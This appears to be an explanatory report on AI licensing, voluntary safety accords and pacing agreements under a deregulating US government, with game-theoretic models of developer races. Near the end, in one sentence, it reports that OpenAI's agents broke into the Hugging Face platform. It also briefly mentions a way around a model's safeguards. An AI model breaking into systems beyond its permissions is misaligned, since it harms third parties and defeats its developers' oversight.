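# Licensing and Safety Agreements Among AI Developers Under a Deregulating Government

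## What licensing, safety agreements and deregulation mean

Licensing and safety agreements are two ways to restrain AI companies. Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to train, use or release a model. In a safety agreement, competing developers commit to following common safety rules. Both matter mainly for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually define these developers by how much computing they use in training, often with a revenue test as well. Most frontier developers are American, and the American government has chosen deregulation, which here means removing binding rules on AI or declining to write any.

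Because of that choice, companies are asking for limits and the government is turning them down. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a federal law that would, among other things, put a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. No new law had followed in the eleven weeks since his first essay on the subject.

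President Trump had already answered such calls in September by saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump refuses because he wants minimal regulation to keep the United States ahead of China.

Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In remarks quoted by Ya Libnan, he argues that a big lab with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses building small custom models can't. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would meet much of this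 objection, but it would not cover small models, which also worry safety advocates because users can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. So people who say they want AI companies restrained may want very different restrictions.

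### Licenses and weaker instruments

An AI license would work like a driver's license. Nobody may drive without one, and the state can refuse it to a person who fails the test or revoke it from a person who drives drunk. Similarly, a developer would need an agency's approval before going ahead with a certain kind of model, and the agency could later withdraw that approval.

Registration only lets the government know who is doing what. A car owner who files the form and pays the fee gets the plates, and no one assesses the owner's driving. An AI developer would register by giving an agency its name and perhaps the size of its training runs.

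Disclosure means giving the public information, such as the ingredients on a food label or the risk reports that AI developers publish, and leaving people to act on it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi values these risk reports but doubts that a law could define them in a way that would be hard for a determined company to game. The post gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

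In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company's reports are true, as an accountant does with a listed company's books. American AI companies are about to get something similar without licensing. Six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. None of the milestones set that day requires the auditor's approval before a release, so an auditor who finds something alarming can report it but can't stop the launch.

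An emergency stop order halts something already under way, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant because of rats in the kitchen. Anthropic received such an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, when an export-control directive required it to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it called the problem minor. It complied anyway and switched both models off for every customer, American or not, as DiMolfetta (2026) also reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

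Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for government approval, while under a stop-order system it can proceed unless officials spot a danger and intervene. Sacks's best-known complaint is about the wait. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling a proposed body for testing and approving models a "DMV for AI," after the state offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses. He expects models to be held up there while China wins. This objection applies to licensing but has little force against stop orders, which hold nobody up in advance. Amodei wants a power to block models, which could take either form depending on whether developers would have to wait for approval.

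The June directive also came from the government that declines to regulate. Deregulation concerns standing rules, and a deregulating government may still intervene forcefully in a single case. National posture is a wider term that covers everything a government says and does about the speed and regulation of AI, including any attempt to stop the states from writing their own rules.

### Agreements from light to heavy

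Safety agreements differ in how much each member gives up. In the least demanding, developers share threat data but don't have to change their products. For example, a company that catches a criminal group using its model to write malware warns the others what to look for. The common protocols for reporting incidents in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, are of this kind.

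Joint testing is more burdensome because it gives outsiders access to things developers would rather keep secret. Developers either run the same tests on one another's models or give all the models to one outside tester.

With common standards, members also agree on what counts as an acceptable result, which is harder than it sounds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior, and that it would use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Testers compute it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, reversing the sign and exponentiating. A perplexity of 10 means that the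 model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely continuations, and a lower figure means better prediction. But the figure depends on which text the testers pick and on how each model cuts text into pieces, so rival companies would have to settle both before they could compare their scores.

Members can then attach consequences to the standards. If they adopt common conditions for release, no member releases a model until it meets them, and a company whose model fails loses sales while it fixes the problem.

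The most demanding agreements restrict training. A pacing agreement limits how fast, or under what conditions, its members develop more capable models. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and this would become a pacing agreement if its rivals signed up to it. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Companies could also adopt that wait by agreement, but Amodei wants it in law, which would also bind companies that never agreed to it.

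Amodei sorts possible agreements between governments in a similar order, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to accept a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The easy agreements can miss the danger that worries people most, since warnings about malware do little about a model that its own developer can't control.

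### Who has promised what to whom

Much of what looks like agreement among AI companies consists of unilateral promises, which a company can usually drop when it likes. Anthropic made such a promise in September when it committed to embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and safety practices. ABC News reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same, adding that his company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. The two companies' policies then matched, but nothing in those public statements made either promise conditional on the other.

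Competitors can act alike without an agreement. If one gas station starts closing at ten and the station on the opposite corner notices and does the same, each owner has made a separate decision. If the owners settle the closing time over the phone, they have an agreement, even if they write nothing down. The difference matters for antitrust liability because a charge of colluding with competitors requires an agreement. It also matters for reliability, because owners who never agreed on a closing time can stay open until midnight tomorrow without breaking a promise.

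The White House accord falls in between. Six companies signed one text that sets common dates, but the text is voluntary, and it says only that the companies "will aim" to meet the date for a board committee to review compliance.

A company acting alone also tends to promise less. Anthropic already applies its own version of the waiting period on self-improvement, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait in Amodei's outline for legislation. The gap is unsurprising, because a company that waits alone loses time while its rivals keep working.

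### Statutes, executive orders and guidance

How long a government rule lasts depends a good deal on who made it. Congress makes a statute by passing a bill in both houses, which the president normally signs. If the president vetoes it, Congress can still enact it with a two-thirds vote in each house. Repealing a statute takes the same procedure, so statutes often outlast the government that passed them, unless a court strikes them down.

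Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but they will need Republican votes to override a veto in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. With every seat filled and every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill, an override would need about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted for it.

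An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. An order can only use powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. The president can order agencies to test the models they buy, for instance, but can't set up a general licensing system for private companies unless a statute authorizes it.

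Agency guidance is weaker again. An agency publishes it to explain how it reads a law or how it intends to enforce it, and can generally withdraw it by publishing something else. The law underneath stays as it was. A company that relied on a friendly enforcement policy could find itself, a few years later, facing new officials who read the same statute differently. (Agencies also issue regulations, which do bind companies. For those they need authority from a statute and usually a round of public comment, and they need another round to undo them.)

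### Four tests of feasibility

Whether a license or a pacing agreement could work depends on whether it is lawful, whether it is in each party's interest, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether it will last.

A company's interest also depends on what its competitors do. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and Anews reports that the company cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Under an agreement, the members share that disadvantage, but a competitor that stays outside still gains from their restraint.

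An arrangement can do well on three of the questions and still fail. Suppose five developers sign a ten-year contract, with heavy penalties for leaving early, in which each agrees to wait 60 days after finishing a new model before using it to help build the next one. Congress has passed a statute permitting the contract, there are no holdouts, and all five would rather wait together than race. The contract is lawful, suits everyone, and looks durable. But the forbidden work would happen inside each company's own data centers, where a model debugging the training code for its successor looks much like a model debugging anything else, so nobody outside could tell who was cheating.

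After a failure like this, a company that can't see whether its rivals are waiting will probably start to suspect that they aren't, and then waiting will no longer be in its interest. Embedded evaluators could show whether companies are waiting, provided that they see what employees see. According to thezvi, they don't yet, because the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

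## How the United States government has treated AI regulation since 2025

"Deregulation" covers several federal actions on AI. The government has repealed rules, declined to write new ones, and tried to stop the states from writing their own. It has offered competitors no legal protection if they agree on safety limits, and in at least one dispute it has punished a company for setting its own limits. Some of these actions matter more to a safety agreement than others. Two developers who want to slow down together can do so without an old reporting rule, but they will hesitate if the government cuts off suppliers it finds too cautious.

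Federal agencies also now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "AI", following Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order's text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order changed the name but not the legal scope, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The statutory definition still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. A program that recommends films therefore counts as SI in a Justice Department memo, though it is far from the superintelligence that Altman and Brockman want to limit.

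### Repealing rules and declining to write new ones

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but it did not create a licensing requirement. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and on January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179 to undo agency actions taken under it. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any such actions that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance." If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption until they did.

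The repeal of Biden's order lifted few restraints on developers, since the order had only required them to report. But a pacing agreement depends on someone knowing which companies are training which models, and the government had begun to collect that information. The order's short life also shows that a safety regime built by executive order may not last.

Six months later the administration published its AI Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In it, the White House told its budget office to work with every agency to find and repeal regulations, guidance, and interagency agreements that "unnecessarily" hinder AI. It also called for a review of all Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations opened under Biden, to make sure that none relied on a theory of liability that would unduly burden AI innovation. The White House described the decision whether and how to release an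 open or closed model as "fundamentally up to the developer," but a licensing system would take that decision away from the developer.

The same plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, which makes the behavior of any particular system hard to predict. It calls for research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, along with testing guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The administration thus accepted a good part of the technical case for caution and responded with research and voluntary testing. That work could still help a future licensing agency, or companies that want to test one another's models, because either would need reliable tests.

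The administration's clearest refusal to write AI rules came on March 20, 2026, when the White House asked Congress, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." It preferred to rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that reads X-rays, and a financial regulator can judge one that trades shares, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a company may train a more capable general-purpose model. The administration also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and to plan for the dangers in consultation with developers, but it did not propose giving them the power to hold a model back.

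The government's preference for industry-led standards leaves room, in theory, for developers to agree on safety rules among themselves. But the government would not enforce those rules against a developer that rejected them.

### Stopping the states

If the federal government doesn't write rules for AI, a state might, and a state law would at least bind every developer that does business there. The administration promised in the Action Plan not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. By December 2025 it had become more opposed to state regulation. Trump directed several agencies to work against state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

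Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge, in court, state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline, through the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

Trump's order required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as the law allowed, make states with such laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. A state with an offending law might then have to sign a binding promise not to enforce it for as long as it received the money. Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard intended to displace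 conflicting state ones.

Utah's HB 286 was an early test of how much state regulation the administration would tolerate. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required AI developers to disclose information but not to get permission before training or releasing models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed its heaviest duties on those with revenue of at least $500 million a year. These larger companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and, according to the Utah public radio station KUER (2026),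 imposed civil penalties on companies that broke the rules.

On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which it declared itself "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The office gave no reasons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the memo, treated it as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states. Michael McKell, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the state senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked.

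The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. The timing suggests that the memo helped to kill it, though the memo had no legal force and state senators can drop a bill for their own reasons. Calling the bill "unfixable" also ruled out any amendment. HB 286 was already much milder than a license, so this should discourage anyone who hopes to win the administration over by proposing something milder. The bill's child protection provisions did not save it either, even though Trump had told his advisers to exclude state child safety laws from any preemption proposal.

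In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, Broadband Breakfast reports. It was a single local race, but it gives little sign that Republican voters punish their politicians for wanting AI rules.

In the March framework the White House went further and asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that it is "inherently interstate" and touches foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general fraud laws and control over their own AI purchases. Combined with the advice against a new federal regulator, this would leave the United States with no government rules for how frontier models are built unless Congress wrote them. The framework was only advice, however, and Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that Congress would find anything like it incredibly hard to pass,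 even under Republican control, because disagreements over AI policy don't follow party lines.

### Private agreements and the cost of restraint

Competitors who agree to delay their products may face an antitrust lawsuit, a risk Congress can remove with an exemption. In the March framework, the White House asked Congress to consider letting copyright holders bargain collectively with AI companies over payment "without incurring antitrust liability." It did not suggest a similar exemption for developers who agree on safety limits.

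That omission is weak evidence of hostility. The framework came out almost six months before Amodei's first essay on pacing, and the administration may not have received such a request by then. Still, whoever drafted the framework knew that antitrust law can hinder a useful agreement and knew how to ask for relief.

The main evidence that the government penalizes restraint is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military but ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to do harm, and Anthropic sued.

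The Pentagon had a fair point, since a military can't easily let a contractor decide which lawful operations it may carry out. It could have bought from another company instead, but the label also pressures other defense contractors to drop the product. It is less clear whether this penalizes restraint in the sense that matters for a pacing agreement, because Anthropic had limited what its customers could do with a model, and nobody in the dispute objected to how fast it trained new ones. Still, since February 2026, a company considering a new safety limit has had to weigh the risk of losing its government contracts.

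### The administration's reasons

In Executive Order 14365, Trump said the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He credited his removal of federal barriers with trillions of dollars of investment. He argued that fifty sets of state rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also objected that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

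The worry about fifty different state rulebooks has some basis. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A small company that sells in every state has to find out which of those laws apply to it. The group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this is weaker evidence than the count of laws. About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue that the group's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, based on his own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

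However, concern for start-ups explains little of the opposition to HB 286, because a company with ten employees doesn't train models using more than 10^26 operations or earn $500 million a year.

Rivalry with China is a more serious objection to both licensing and pacing. If American developers observed the waiting period in Amodei's outline and Chinese developers didn't, the American lead would shrink. How much that matters depends on the size of the lead and on how much the waiting period would improve safety.

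The administration's conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea of an all-out race. In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Computing power is among the things Chinese developers most need to catch up, though supporters of the sales can argue that they keep those developers dependent on American technology. A government that can consider such sales might also be able to consider a short wait for safety testing.

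### Where the government still steps in

The administration's most forceful intervention in the AI industry was the export-control directive of June 2026, after which Anthropic switched off two models. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describe the result as a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system." They want any new AI law to limit the export-control power, because otherwise officials could ignore the law's procedures and issue another directive. This should worry supporters of licensing as much as opponents, because companies can't prepare for an order whose grounds they learn afterwards, if at all, the way they could for a license with a known test.

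The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an agency official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. The agency can force companies to hand over documents in such an investigation, which can end with a binding order or without any action.

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department in a memo dated October 13, which the department published on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommends enforcement priorities and develops guidance for prosecutors. Blanche was concerned with misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so much of the work will protect AI developers from others. The task force must also advise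 on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation."

The Justice Department's new AI task force absorbed Bondi's task force for suing states over their AI laws, including its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The same group therefore coordinates prosecutions for AI-enabled fraud and handles litigation against state AI laws. It also includes a representative from the department's Antitrust Division. Developers who want to know how the government would treat a safety agreement at least have one place to ask, though the people there are also responsible for keeping regulation light.

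On December 3 the Department of Justice published a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will judge companies' handling of AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department won't act as a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance creates no new legal obligations. Prosecutors will apply the same principles to AI that they apply to any other product. A developer isn't criminally liable merely because its model does something the developer did not plan. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or for willful blindness, in which managers chose not to know.

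The memo may still change what companies do. They should be ready to tell prosecutors how they track risks, what their AI is authorized to do and how managers learn of incidents. Instructing a system to follow the law isn't enough to show that a compliance program works. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious program even if it failed to prevent the misconduct, and early detection followed by self-reporting counts strongly in the company's favor. This gives companies a reason to pay for monitoring and incident records, which a safety agreement would also need. But prosecutors act only after a crime, so the memo poses no threat to a company that trains a dangerous model without breaking any existing law.

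### What a divided government can enact

The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 can't override Trump's veto on their own. With 56 Senate seats, they also need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most bills, including ordinary AI bills.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more than a dozen AI proposals in Congress. The Casar and Sanders bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and he would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner proposes testing under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law firm sees bipartisan interest in several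 areas but calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

The election result doesn't settle what voters want from such bills. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so some of them may have been thinking about their electricity costs. Congress has found it easier to agree on that issue. On November 9 the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for electricity customers near data centers. That margin would survive a veto if it held through final passage, and no measure on licensing AI models has come close to it.

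Congress can also put a measure into a bill that the president badly wants to sign. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Export limits are easier to attach than a license requirement for American developers because they better fit the administration's talk of a race with China.

Democrats are in a stronger position to block a law that would stop states from regulating AI development. Such a law was already hard to pass in a Republican Congress, and Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the House bill closest to what the industry wants, is now rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. Trump can still sue states, issue orders and choose the government's suppliers without a new law, although the courts may stop him and Congress has to approve the money.

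Congress can also investigate AI companies without the president's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena the companies, and Democrats have signaled that they will look into how the companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Whichever panel holds the hearings could make a developer explain under oath why it released a model, but could not make the developer delay its next release.

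## Why competing developers find it hard to slow down on their own

A developer could slow down without Congress by starting its next training run later or using fewer chips. But "Pacing the Frontier," a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, acknowledges that no lab can realistically do this alone because of "intense competitive pressure," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signers want Washington to back an international framework that could slow everyone. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

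### A game with two developers

In a simple example, two equally strong developers each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit and the chance of avoiding a disaster. If both slow down, each gets 6. If both race, they take more risk and neither pulls ahead, so each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0.

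If its rival slows down, a developer gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If its rival races, the developer gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. Both developers therefore race and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both slowed down. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise can get 8 by breaking its own.

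A penalty for racing can change this. Let p be the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives p = 2.5. A developer that races then gets 8 − p if its rival slows down and 3 − p if its rival also races.

If p is below 2, racing is still best for each developer whatever the other does. If p is between 2 and 3, each does best by copying the other. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone. If p is above 3, slowing is best whatever the other does.

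| Payoff to one developer | Both slow | It races, rival slows | It slows, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| p = 2.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p = 2.5, legal cost of 1 for slowing together | 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| p = 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

When p is between 2 and 3, the outcome depends on how likely each developer thinks its rival is to slow down. If a developer puts that probability at q, slowing brings it 6q on average, and racing brings (8 − p)q + (3 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 5q + 3 − p. Slowing is better when q is greater than 3 − p. At p = 2.5, a developer does better by slowing only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow down. At p = 2.1, it must be more than 90 percent sure.

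Now suppose that slowing down together exposes each developer to a legal risk, such as an antitrust suit, that lowers its expected payoff by 1. At p = 2.5, each developer gets 5 instead of 6 if both slow down, but a developer that races against a slow rival still gets 5.5, so racing dominates again. Trust doesn't help, because a developer does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down. To change that, the penalty p would have to rise above 3. The developers could try to avoid the legal risk by slowing down without an agreement, but then each would have less reason to trust the other.

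A government can change these numbers. It can raise p by punishing developers that race, and it can add or remove the legal risk of slowing together. It can also reward speed. At p = 2.5, a government contract worth 1 to any developer that races would cancel part of the penalty and make racing the dominant strategy again. A government can also build or weaken trust through the information it collects about who is training what.

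The American government sets no penalty for training quickly, has offered no antitrust exemption for safety agreements and no longer makes developers report large training runs. Its dispute with Anthropic suggests that a cautious company can lose contracts, which affects the choice much as a reward for speed would. But the government didn't create the dilemma. Both developers race even in the table's first row, where the government does nothing, so a neutral government would not be enough to produce a slowdown.

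Investors reward speed too. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock offerings in September, although OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it worked on safety.

Developers sometimes slow down on their own, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An incident like that makes racing look riskier to the company involved, but it may not change how its rivals see the risk.

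### What the published race models add

The payoffs in the game above are given, but researchers have also built models in which the payoffs depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early one, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

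If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. If there are two teams with half as much enmity, they take full precautions.

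In this model of a race between two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. The result is only limited evidence against agreements that rely on openness, because the teams choose only once and so can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that cheats.

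*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other by continuously adjusting their development speed, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed g, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

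Whether pacing or all-out racing is stable depends on the "effective hazard," a measure of how dangerous it is to race starting from the point where safety research has kept up. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between those values, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effect resembles that of p in the two-developer game, with fear of disaster replacing a penalty.

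Self-interested firms could in principle pace themselves without government help, but only if the danger is high enough and, in practice, they believe it is. Even then, they can get stuck racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples between the cutoffs, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, while a leader that races at once gets 0.3448. This difference of less than 2 percent is enough to make the leader race.

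Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a single cautious company can achieve. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between research that makes models more capable, safety research and serving customers. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by more than a threshold. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the threshold is the monthly discount rate r. For a racing lab it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 0.25 percent under the common rule and 8.3 percent, about 33 times as high, for a racing lab. A racing lab's threshold is higher because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates and keeps the whole benefit of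 its head start.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe along the way. A rule binding all the labs extends this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This 18-percentage-point reduction, about 27 percent of what that rule would achieve, would still benefit the public, but the lab would sacrifice its own chance of winning the market.

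These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model is not evidence that competition is that fierce. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. The rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of computing power. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk falls only from 75 to 47 percent.

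Additional competitors make racing worse in most of these models. In Gan's scenario, the share of computing power that labs devote to capability research rises from 11 percent with two labs to 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety toward speed. Above a critical market size, firms in the paper's model race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

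### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

If every American developer agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could still race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warning that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China." Some of the premises behind this argument are much better supported than others.

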